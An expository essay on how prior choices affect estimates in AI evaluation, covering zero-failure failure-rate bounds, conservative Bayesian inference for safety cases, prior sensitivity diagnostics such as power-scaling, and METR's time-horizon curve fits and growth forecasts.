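Suppose an AI system completes 200 independent trials without a failure, and an assessor wants to estimate its failure rate. She considers three priors from the beta family, a standard choice for unknown rates. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, so after *n* trials without a failure the posterior mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, a conventional default, is Beta(0.5, 0.5). The third, Beta(0.1, 0.9), has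 a mean of 10% but puts much of its probability very close to zero.

| Prior | Probability it gave to 200 clean trials | Posterior mean failure rate | 95% upper credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| Jeffreys | 4% | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 55% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the trials provide little evidence about which is right. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 200 trials without a failure, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 90% chance. Observing no failures therefore favours the lower rate by only about 2.5 to 1.

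An equal average of the three posterior means is 0.26%, which happens to be close to the Jeffreys figure, but the uniform prior contributes 62% of it. When estimates differ by large factors, an equal average depends mostly on the largest. Here, replacing the lowest estimate with zero would reduce the average only to 0.25%, while doubling the highest would raise it to 0.43%.

Updating the weights creates the opposite problem. If the three priors start with equal weights, Beta(0.1, 0.9) ends with 92% of the weight because it gave the clean record the highest probability, and the average falls to 0.07%. When there have been no failures, the marginal likelihood is always higher for priors concentrated nearer a failure rate of zero, and a prior with all its probability at zero would have received even more weight.

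A prior predictive check would not expose the problem with the optimistic prior, Beta(0.1, 0.9), either. Under the uniform prior, every number of failures from 0 to 200 is equally likely, and under the Jeffreys prior, 200 failures are as likely as none. Both are absurd for a system that has already passed its developer's tests. Beta(0.1, 0.9) usually produces few or no failures, which is plausible, but it also puts a 12% probability on failure rates below one in a billion. Simulated sets of 200 trials cannot reveal this, because a rate of one in a billion and a rate of one in a hundred thousand both produce no failures in almost every set.

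The assessor could avoid priors by reporting the exact 95% upper confidence bound, which is the failure rate at which the chance of 200 clean trials is 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Like every figure in the table, it assumes independent trials. If the 200 trials were 20 prompts run ten times each, and repeated runs always gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be about 14%.

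### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

The confidence bound leaves out everything the assessor knew before testing, and using a beta prior means claiming much more than she knew. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this, originally for software such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor states a few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the least support to the safety claim, so the result is the pessimistic end of a robust Bayesian range.

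Suppose her only belief is that there is a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering target ε. She wants to claim that the rate is at most p, which is higher than ε. After n clean trials, the worst prior puts all its probability on two points. The share θ goes at ε itself, since clean trials are less likely there than at any lower rate. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where the claim is false but clean trials are as likely as they can be while it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

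lowest confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With a target of 0.1% and 200 clean trials, the results are:

| Prior confidence in the 0.1% target | Lowest confidence that the rate is at most 1% | Bound claimed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 86% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 96% | 0.9% |

The conservative answer can therefore be stricter or looser than the confidence bound of 1.5%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found the same for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They asked how many miles without a fatality would support 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 10.9 fatal events per billion miles. A RAND Corporation study had calculated 275 million miles using classical statistics. The conservative method required 69 million miles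 with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

The strong belief needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. These subsystems use no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles.

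A single failure changes which prior is worst. After one fatality, the 90% share moves from the engineering target to the lowest rate the assessor allows, because a fatality is least likely there. Zhao and colleagues set that limit at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, reasoning that hardware sometimes fails however good the software is. To claim fewer than 4.12 fatal events per billion miles after one fatality, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Raising the limit to 10⁻¹² would reduce the 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion. Although the method needs only a few numbers instead of a complete prior, its answer can depend heavily on the lower limit, which may seem a minor technical detail.

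The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an optimistic answer. In the 200-trial example with 80% prior confidence, the worst prior for the 1% claim gives an expected failure rate of 0.135%, while another prior that fits the same belief gives 0.142%. The difference is small here, but reusing the first prior would understate the worst-case expected failure rate.

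Later work relaxes other assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor state how confident she is that one test's outcome makes the same outcome more or less likely in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed, not how. They found that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI developer whose incident log doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks may have a similar problem.

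### Use in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulators introduced the practice in 1965, and several AI researchers want frontier developers to adopt it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in some deployments, frontier AI systems meet a standard definition of safety-critical, because a failure could kill people or seriously damage property.

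Salako and Muhammad's monitor is a recent application of conservative Bayesian inference to one AI component. Work on whole frontier systems has approached confidence differently. Barrett and colleagues analyzed a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. One of their two methods multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes independence. The other adds the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. The sum is conservative because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed it, however the components depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims about future events.

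Conservative Bayesian inference is best suited to safety cases that rely on repeated trials with a clear definition of failure, such as attempts to get past a filter. It is less useful for a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, since nobody can list the trials.

### Whether pessimism belongs in an estimate

Critics object that a deliberately pessimistic prior mixes a policy choice into an estimate. They argue that an estimate should give the assessor's honest probability, and that the consequences of being wrong should be considered later, when someone decides what to do. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 1% chance that the failure rate exceeds 1%, but the conservative method reports up to 4%. A company that weighs the cost of safeguards against expected losses could then buy too many, and a reader could not recover the 1% from the published figure. The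 distortion grows when several cautious figures enter one calculation, since doubling each of five factors makes their product 32 times as large. Zhao and colleagues give the critics some support when they defend the extra miles required after fatalities as being "in the interest of public safety".

Defenders reply that a safety claim needs a bound rather than an estimate. "At least 96% confidence" is true under every prior that fits the stated belief, including the assessor's own if she has one, and it requires no judgment about how bad a failure would be. A regulator makes the policy judgment when deciding to require 95% confidence instead of 80%. Zhao and colleagues add that a complete prior usually contains assumptions nobody can justify, and that these can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

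The reply is convincing when the question is whether a system meets a fixed threshold and the assessor labels the answer as a bound. It doesn't justify using that bound in a cost-benefit calculation, which needs an expected value, or to rank systems whose assessors could defend different amounts of prior belief. The assessor must also still use judgement to choose the beliefs, and that choice moved the bound in the 200-trial example from 2.6% to 0.9%.

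Conservatism also has a drawback that its defenders acknowledge. If the assessor's only stated belief concerns a target of 0.1%, the method gives no confidence in any stricter claim, because the worst prior can always put the share θ exactly at 0.1%. A million clean trials would not change this, although few people would still find a rate of 0.1% plausible after seeing them. To claim anything stricter, the assessor needs evidence for a further belief about lower rates.

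## Separating the prior's influence from the data's

Even if the assessor defends her prior well, readers may want to know how much of the published interval comes from the prior and how much from the tests. The simplest methods for finding out use results she already has. More complex methods can also show whether a prior matters because it contradicts the data or because there are too few data to outweigh it.

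### Replaying the same data

The most direct method is to repeat the analysis with a different prior and change nothing else, as the assessor did with her three settings. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which describes software for documenting priors in clinical trials, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance calls for a similar check, in which companies show that a trial's conclusions hold up under other priors.

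*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* applies the method to AI testing in a replay experiment from November 2026. The task was to predict an AI system's results on benchmark items after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 of its outcomes on other items from the same benchmark. The experiment covered 79 system–benchmark pairs, with eight random splits of the items for each. The revealed outcomes, and the hidden ones to be predicted, were the same for every prior.

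Each prior had a mean, its predicted success rate, and a concentration, the number of observed outcomes it counted for. One series of runs kept the concentration at 2 and used means of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Another kept the means the researchers had estimated from public results and used concentrations of 0.5, 1, 2, 8 and 32. The Brier score measured accuracy as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

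After 31 outcomes, the scores for all the means at concentration 2 lay between 0.174150 and 0.175078. A short formula explains why they are so close. If two priors have the same concentration κ and means m and m′, their predictions after n outcomes differ by

κ/(κ + n) × |m − m′|

With a concentration of κ = 2, priors with means of 0.1 and 0.9 start 80 percentage points apart. The gap shrinks to 53 points after one outcome, 18 after seven and 5 after 31. A more concentrated prior loses influence much more slowly. At κ = 32, the prior still has 51% of the weight after 31 outcomes. The score at this concentration was 0.191871.

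The prior mattered far more when the predictor had seen few outcomes. Before the first outcome, the prediction is the prior mean. With prior means of 0.1 and 0.9, one prediction then has a squared error of 0.01 on any item and the other 0.81, so the two priors' scores average 0.41. In a weighted average over all six stages, these priors still scored worse (0.242 and 0.232) than a prior with a mean of 0.5 (0.200). The estimated means, which drew on 17.7 million public responses, did no better on average than a mean of 0.5.

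Estimates of rare failures can still depend heavily on the prior after 31 outcomes, even when scores are stable. Suppose a system succeeds on all 31 items. At concentration 2, the prior with mean 0.9 then gives a failure rate of 0.6%, and the prior with mean 0.1 gives 5.5%. If 0.6% is right, the second estimate is nine times too high but worsens the Brier score by only about 0.002. The priors differ even more in the tail, where the probability that the failure rate exceeds 10% is 0.2% under the first and 12% under the second. The paper does not test the coverage of its credible intervals, and its researchers had tuned their method repeatedly on the same 79 pairings.

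### Comparing variances and intervals

The between-setting share, which comes from the law of total variance, summarizes a replay in one number. It was 57% in the invented example, but changing the grid's spacing moved it between 25% and 75%, and replacing equal weights with updated ones would lower it to 46%. The share measures how much the estimates differ between settings, not how much the priors influence them. If all three priors were centred on 8 hours, the share would be zero even if each prior outweighed the tests a hundred to one.

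Comparing the prior's width with the posterior's requires only one setting. The usual measure is the proportional fall in variance. If the prior has weight w₀ and the tests have weight w, the variance falls from 1/w₀ to 1/(w₀ + w), so the proportional fall is

1 − w₀/(w₀ + w) = w/(w₀ + w)

This is the tests' share of the total weight. It is 50% under all three settings and, like the posterior variance, cannot reveal a conflict.

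Outside the normal case, the variance can rise. In the replay experiment, the prior with mean 0.9 and concentration 2 has a variance of 0.03. If the first outcome is a failure, the estimated success rate drops from 90% to 60% and the variance doubles to 0.06. The measure is then −100%, even though the failure changed the estimate a great deal.

Comparing an interval with the one from the tests alone shows how far the prior has shifted the estimate. The high prior setting gives an interval of 6 to 42 hours, and the tests alone give 2 to 31 hours. The prior has therefore doubled the central estimate from 8 to 16 hours and shortened the interval from 3.9 doublings to 2.8. Readers can make this comparison if the assessor publishes both intervals.

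Sometimes the data alone give no useful interval. In the capability scores from Prunty and colleagues, for example, the answers could not determine the overall level. Using a flat prior as a stand-in for no prior also requires choosing a scale. A prior flat over hours, rather than over doublings, would centre the assessor's estimate on about 13 hours instead of 8.

### How many observations a prior is worth

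A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, gave a general way to calculate it. They start from an extremely vague prior with the same mean, update it with m hypothetical observations, and find the m at which the resulting posterior most closely matches the actual prior in the curvature of its log density at the prior's mean.

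A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is worth *a* + *b* observations. For a normal prior, the number is the variance of a single observation divided by the prior variance. If the assessor's test estimate is the average of 25 results, each with a standard error of 5 doublings, each of her priors has a variance of 1 and is worth 5²/1 = 25 results, as many as she has. Morita and colleagues consider a prior worth one observation reasonable for a data set of ten, but think one worth 20 would dominate the data.

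Experts can use the number to check their own judgement. In a planned trial of two cancer drugs together, the elicited priors for each drug on its own were worth about 547 and 757 patients. Morita and colleagues note that a clinician whose experience came from earlier trials of around 100 patients each should reconsider such answers, though in this case there was substantial experience with each drug. The prior as a whole was worth only 1.5 patients, because nobody had data on the combination.

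A prior with a small effective sample size can still have a large influence on the estimate. In the example of 200 trials without a failure, the Jeffreys prior and Beta(0.1, 0.9) are each worth only one trial, yet they give failure rates of 0.25% and 0.05%. This is because, with no failures, the estimate is nearly proportional to *a*, however small *a* + *b* is.

The definition of effective sample size is also ambiguous for a grid of priors. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) combined two normal priors, each worth 25 observations, into an equal mixture. Averaging the two sizes gives 25, matching the mixture's variance gives 12.5, and the Morita method gives 0 because the curvature vanishes at the mixture's mean. Their own method averages the curvature over the whole prior and gives 13.7. They prefer it because it is the only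 one that passes a consistency test, which requires the expected effective sample size after N more observations to equal the prior's plus N.

The assessor's three settings, combined into one mixture prior, are worth 25, 7, 4 or 9 results, depending on which of the same four calculations is used. The Morita method gives the lowest of these figures, but *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) warns that it can also give rather high figures for mixtures, because it is evaluated at a single point.

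None of these calculations uses the actual data. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) point out in *Being an informed Bayesian* that such calculations therefore cannot show whether the prior helped or hurt. They instead count the extra observations that an analyst with a vague baseline prior would need to reach the same uncertainty as one using the prior in question.

Suppose the true horizon is 8 hours and uncertainty is measured by the posterior's average squared distance from the truth. With a flat prior and n results, this averages 50/n, half from the posterior's variance and half from the chance error in its centre. With 25 results, the high setting gives 0.5 for the variance, 0.25 for chance error and 1 for the prior's bias, a total of 1.75. A flat prior would need 50/1.75, or about 29 results, to match that. The high setting is therefore worth about 4 extra results instead of the nominal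 25, while the middle setting is worth about 42. With 100 results, the high setting's value falls to about −4, so the assessor would do better with a flat prior. In practice she does not know the true horizon, so Reimherr and colleagues estimate the comparison by repeatedly analysing small subsets of the data, which is difficult with only a few long tasks.

### Testing for prior-data conflict

A more common check for prior-data conflict uses the distribution of results that the prior predicted. George Box proposed it in 1980. Under the high setting, the test estimate should follow a normal distribution centred at x = 5 with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the actual estimate was 3. Its standardised distance from the centre is

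z = (3 − 5)/√2 = −1.41

The probability of an estimate at least this far from the centre, in either direction, is 16%, so there is no evidence of conflict by the conventional 5% threshold. The test results were lower than someone who believed the 32-hour figure would expect, but an unlucky draw of tasks could explain the difference.

Penn's software reports four other measures alongside this probability, including the gap measured in prior standard deviations (2 in this case) and the overlap between the prior and the likelihood (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Penn cautions that all five depend on the same gap and two widths, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence.

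Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov developed a more general version, which calculates the probability, under the prior, of data at least as improbable as the data observed. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) explains that they argued for using only the features of the data that affect the likelihood. The order in which an AI model passed its tasks, for example, might look odd but have nothing to do with the prior. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) uses their version and takes a small probability as a sign that the true value lies in the prior's tails and that the prior may need changing.

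### Power-scaling

Power-scaling measures how the posterior responds when the prior or the likelihood is made slightly stronger or weaker. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α, leave the likelihood unchanged, and measure how much the posterior changes. They then scale the likelihood and leave the prior unchanged. An α above 1 strengthens the scaled part, and an α below 1 weakens it.

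For a normal prior, the power α divides the standard deviation by √α and leaves the centre where it was. This multiplies the prior's weight, and so its effective sample size, by α. Raising the likelihood to the power 2 is like having twice as many independent results with the same average. If the prior has power α and the likelihood has power β, the posterior mean under the high setting is

(5α + 3β)/(α + β)

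and the posterior variance is 1/(α + β).

| Change to the high setting | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | about 6 to 42 hours |
| Prior to the power 0.5 | 12.7 hours | about 4 to 39 hours |
| Prior to the power 2 | 20 hours | about 9 to 44 hours |
| Likelihood to the power 0.5 | 20 hours | about 7 to 61 hours |
| Likelihood to the power 2 | 12.7 hours | about 6 to 28 hours |

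Strengthening the prior raises the estimate and strengthening the data lowers it, as is typical when the two conflict. The 16-hour estimate is a compromise between a prior at 32 hours and tests at 8, and depends on the weight given to each. If the assessor ran a second batch of tests with the same average result, the estimate would fall to 12.7 hours.

Most real analyses have no such formula. The software represents the posterior by thousands of random draws, which power-scaling reuses. The scaled posterior is proportional to p(x)^α L(x) and the original to p(x)L(x), so their ratio is proportional to p(x)^(α − 1). Weighting each draw by p(x)^(α − 1), a method called importance sampling, turns a sample from the original posterior into a weighted sample from the scaled one.

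With α = 2 under the high setting, draws at 8, 16 and 32 hours get relative weights of 0.135, 0.607 and 1. Given enough draws, the weighted average on the log scale corresponds to 20 hours, which matches the table. To scale the likelihood instead of the prior, the analyst weights each draw by L(x)^(α − 1).

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few draws carry nearly all the weight. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore smooth the largest weights, using a method that also warns the analyst when the estimates are untrustworthy. They also keep α close to 1. Their software compares the original posterior with those at α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01, using a distance d between cumulative distribution curves that runs from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is

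D = [d(α = 1.01) + d(α = 1/1.01)] / (2 log₂ 1.01)

Dividing by log₂ 1.01 expresses the change as a rate per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a D of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity, though they say analysts can adjust this threshold. For a normal posterior, a D of 0.05 means roughly that doubling α moves the mean by 0.3 standard deviations or changes the standard deviation by 30%.

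The diagnosis depends on both the prior's D and the likelihood's D. The software's help page, *sensitivity diagnostic*, gives the two warnings in the table.

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Above 0.05 | No warning: the data dominate |
| Above 0.05 | Above 0.05 | "prior-data conflict" |
| Above 0.05 | Below 0.05 | "strong prior / weak likelihood" |

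Under the high setting, doubling either power moves the mean by about half a posterior standard deviation. Both sensitivities therefore exceed the threshold, and the diagnosis is prior-data conflict.

Kallioinen and colleagues illustrate weak data with a researcher who expects an event in about 1 case in 1,000 and then observes 100 cases without one. A Beta(1, 999) prior would express that expectation, and the posterior mean is then 0.091%. Doubling the prior's power lowers the mean to 0.048%, but doubling the likelihood's power lowers it only to 0.083%. The prior and the data don't conflict, but 100 cases provide little information about so rare an event, so the estimate mostly reflects the researcher's expectation. An AI developer with a short record of test runs without a failure is in the same position.

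In one of their case studies, the check caught a mistake. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which seemed harmless. Power-scaling flagged only the coefficient for wrist size, with sensitivities of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less in size than waists do, so the same prior was far more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. After they rescaled the priors, the wrist estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared. They stress that analysts should not keep adjusting priors until the warnings stop. If a prior expresses real knowledge, a conflict with the data might not be a reason to change it.

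### What the checks miss

Power-scaling and Box's check can disagree about whether there is a conflict, because Box's check measures how surprising the data are under the prior, while power-scaling measures how much the posterior depends on the relative weights of the prior and the likelihood. The high setting gets a conflict warning from power-scaling, but a probability of 16% from Box's check. If the prior's standard deviation at that setting were 0.1 instead of 1, Box's probability would fall to 4.7%, just under the usual threshold. The power-scaling diagnosis would change to "strong prior / weak likelihood", because the prior would have a hundred times the weight of the tests and doubling the likelihood would hardly move the estimate.

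Testing small changes to one prior also reveals little about the effect of switching to a distant one. The check gives no warning for the middle setting, because raising its prior to any power leaves the estimate at 8 hours, and doubling the power reduces the posterior's standard deviation by only 18%. Yet that prior supplies half the information, and replacing it with the high setting's prior would double the estimate. In another case study by Kallioinen and colleagues, on children with ear infections, an unreasonable prior on one parameter triggered a warning for that parameter only, although the estimated treatment effects had also changed.

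A uniform prior never triggers a power-scaling warning, because any power of a constant is a constant. In the example with 200 clean trials, the uniform prior would show no sensitivity, even though switching to the Jeffreys prior halves the estimated failure rate. An assessor who uses power-scaling still needs to rerun the analysis under priors that other people hold.

In a hierarchical model, it is less clear what counts as the prior. The assessor learned a prior from six earlier AI models, whose test results determined its width. That prior had twice the weight of the new AI model's tests, so it could be credited with two-thirds of the information, even though it also reflects test data. The same question arises with METR's alternative fits, which pull each AI model's slope towards the average. *Prior Effective Sample Size in Conditionally Independent Hierarchical Models* (Morita, Thall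 and Müller, 2012) gives a separate definition of effective sample size for each of the two levels of prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues recommend power-scaling only the top-level prior in a hierarchical model, because scaling both levels would affect the lower one twice. They also note that scaling the likelihood imitates having more observations within each group, which here means more test results per AI model. To learn how much AI models differ, the assessor would need to test more of them, and scaling the likelihood does not imitate that.

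All these methods assume the likelihood is correct. Suppose the tasks in the suite are easier than real work of the same length, so that the test estimate is one doubling too high. Correcting this would lower the posterior means under the three settings from 4, 8 and 16 hours to about 3, 6 and 11. The between-setting share would still be 57%, the proportional fall in variance would still be 50%, and each prior would still be worth 25 results, so none of these measures would reveal the error. Raising the likelihood to a higher power would not reveal it either, because this has the same effect as adding more of the same unrepresentative tasks, which makes the biased estimate look more precise.

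## Time horizons and rates of AI progress as test cases

Published checks on time horizons and rates of AI progress are harder to interpret than the invented example because they mostly change something other than the prior. METR's March 2026 note on its time horizons and Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated vary penalties, curves and data and report how far the estimate moves, but neither averages over a grid of priors. METR's note does compare three treatments of a curve's slope that amount to three prior settings, and its tests give a reason to prefer one.

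### The penalty on steep curves

METR fits a separate curve to each AI model's results. If h is the AI model's 50% time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h this is 1/2. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how far apart the 50% and 80% time horizons are. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives

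80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

Until March 2026, METR's program chose h and β to maximise

C × ℓ − β²

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, weighted to limit the influence of large families of similar tasks, and C was 10. Dividing by C and taking the exponential turns this into the likelihood times e^(−β²/C). The second factor is the normal prior on the slope, with a variance proportional to C, so the fitted curve was the peak of a posterior. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which multiplies the prior's standard deviation by 100 and makes the prior practically flat.

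A prior centred on a slope of zero is hard to defend, because an AI model with that slope would succeed half the time on tasks of any length. METR calls the penalty a mistake. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability also penalises slopes, in this case those of the test questions. But Epoch AI chose the penalty's strength so that 95% of the slopes would fall within a factor of ten of the median, an assumption that readers can at least judge for plausibility.

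The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the time horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose a strong AI model succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer ones. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 2 × 4 = 8 hours. With a slope of 0.9, it reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours. For a weak AI model that succeeds on 20% of 1-hour tasks, the same change of slope lowers the time horizon from 15 minutes to about 13. METR found this pattern in its own results, and removing the penalty cut recent AI models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

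METR's confidence intervals could not have revealed the problem, because every refit behind them used the same penalty.

### Other curves for the same results

After removing the penalty, METR tried eleven alternative ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995 to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others use curves with thicker tails, and the simplest averages the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% time horizon varied by a factor of 2, and the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

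Much of the variation comes from how each method handles failures on very easy tasks. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on such tasks, but the AI model manages only 90%. The curve's average log score is then

0.9 × ln(0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.001) = −0.69

A curve that predicted 50% would score the same. The fitting program avoids so large a penalty by making the slope shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made the record strictly better, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

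The estimate depends more on which tasks are in the suite than on the choice of curve. According to METR, the uncertainty from the tasks is often a factor of two in each direction. An interval of that size has a variance of about 0.26 on the doubling scale. By the law of total variance, averaging over the curves would add the variance between their estimates. If those estimates are spread evenly across a 1.5-fold range, which is 0.58 doublings wide, the added variance is only 0.03 and would widen the interval by about 5%.

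Averaging would change the centre of the interval more than its width. METR's standard curve gives a time horizon for Opus 4.6 near the top of the range, so weighting the curves equally would lower the estimate from 12 hours to about 10. Whether that improves the estimate depends on whether the other curves deserve equal weight.

The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider than a factor of two. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that Joel Becker of METR described it as "real uncertainty". Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty, which is why the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed on version 1.1 of the suite.

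### Why a shared slope predicted best

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve to the rest and predicting each AI model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison using twelve measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better than separate slopes on eleven of them.

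Using one shared slope for every AI model can predict better than estimating each slope separately, even if the true slopes differ. Suppose the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the tests measure each one with a standard error of 0.3. The separate estimates then have an average squared error of 0.09, while the average slope has an average squared error of 0.01. In METR's tests, predictions kept improving as the slope estimates were pulled more strongly towards the average.

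The three prior settings for the slope are therefore the old penalty, the flat prior that remains when the penalty is removed, and the shared slope. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours under the flat prior, where it has its own slope, and about 8.4 hours under the shared slope. Weighting these two estimates equally would ignore the evidence that the shared slope predicts better.

Held-out results barely separated the low, middle and high settings in the invented example. They are more useful here because the same prior applies to the slope of each of 20 AI models, so small improvements add up. But a better average score doesn't prove that the shared slope is right for Opus 4.6. If the strongest AI models have shallower curves, sharing a slope makes their estimated time horizons too short.

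### Errors in the human times

All these curves treat the human time for each task as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For tasks without a successful timed attempt, METR's staff estimated the length, and 80% of such estimates fall within about a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest AI models.

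METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 50% time horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, separate slope and 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
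| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The largest estimate is 1.4 times the smallest before the correction and 1.15 times the smallest afterwards, so most of the disagreement between the curves seems to come from a fault in the data that affected some curves more than others. The uncorrected estimates average about 10.6 hours, well above all four corrected ones. METR warns against relying on the exact figures, because the extrapolation is very uncertain and the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

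*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the time horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, which works against METR's correction. If all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way.

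The time it takes for horizons to double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This is because multiplying every time horizon by the same factor c only adds a constant on the log scale:

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The trend line moves up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's strongest human testers did the hardest tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

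### What held-out results can settle

When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans, they found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises about as steadily as METR's logistic curve assumes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

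Their two new statistical models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on every measure they report. Most of the improvement was for AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's intervals account for uncertainty about which tasks were sampled but not about the shape of the curve, so for these models the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

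One of the measures grades a time horizon directly. For the time horizon at probability q, a failure on a shorter task costs q points and a success on a longer task costs 1 − q. Suppose an AI model succeeds on a proportion p of tasks of a certain length. Placing the time horizon above that length costs q(1 − p) per attempt on average, and placing it below costs (1 − q)p. The difference is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

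Moving the time horizon past those tasks therefore helps as long as p is greater than q, and the best time horizon is where the success rate falls to exactly q.

This measure can compare two time horizons only if the suite contains tasks with lengths between them. On version 1.1, estimates of 40 and 400 hours would get the same score. For the strongest AI models, the assumed shape of the curve still determines the answer.

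Held-out results also cannot show whether the tasks resemble real work, or whether human time is a meaningful measure of their difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume both. They found that METR's estimates, after rescaling, almost exactly match the general ability scores from their own analysis. METR's curve may therefore measure ability well even where converting that ability into human hours is misleading.

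### Growth curves that agree about the past

Forecasts add another assumption, the shape of the trend over time. Suppose an AI model has a time horizon of 8 hours now (x = 3 on the log scale) and t is the number of years from now. Two possible trends are

x = 3 + 3t

x = 3 + 3t + 0.3t(t + 2)

A forecaster might consider two curves for AI time horizons on a log scale. The first is a straight line that doubles every four months, and the second bends upwards. Over the past two years they never differ by more than 0.3 doublings, or about 20%, but two years from now the straight line gives 512 hours and the bending curve about 2,700. If 11 AI models spread evenly over the past two years each had an error of half a doubling, their results would typically favour the true curve by less than 3 to 1, so the forecast would still depend heavily on the forecaster's initial weights for the two curves.

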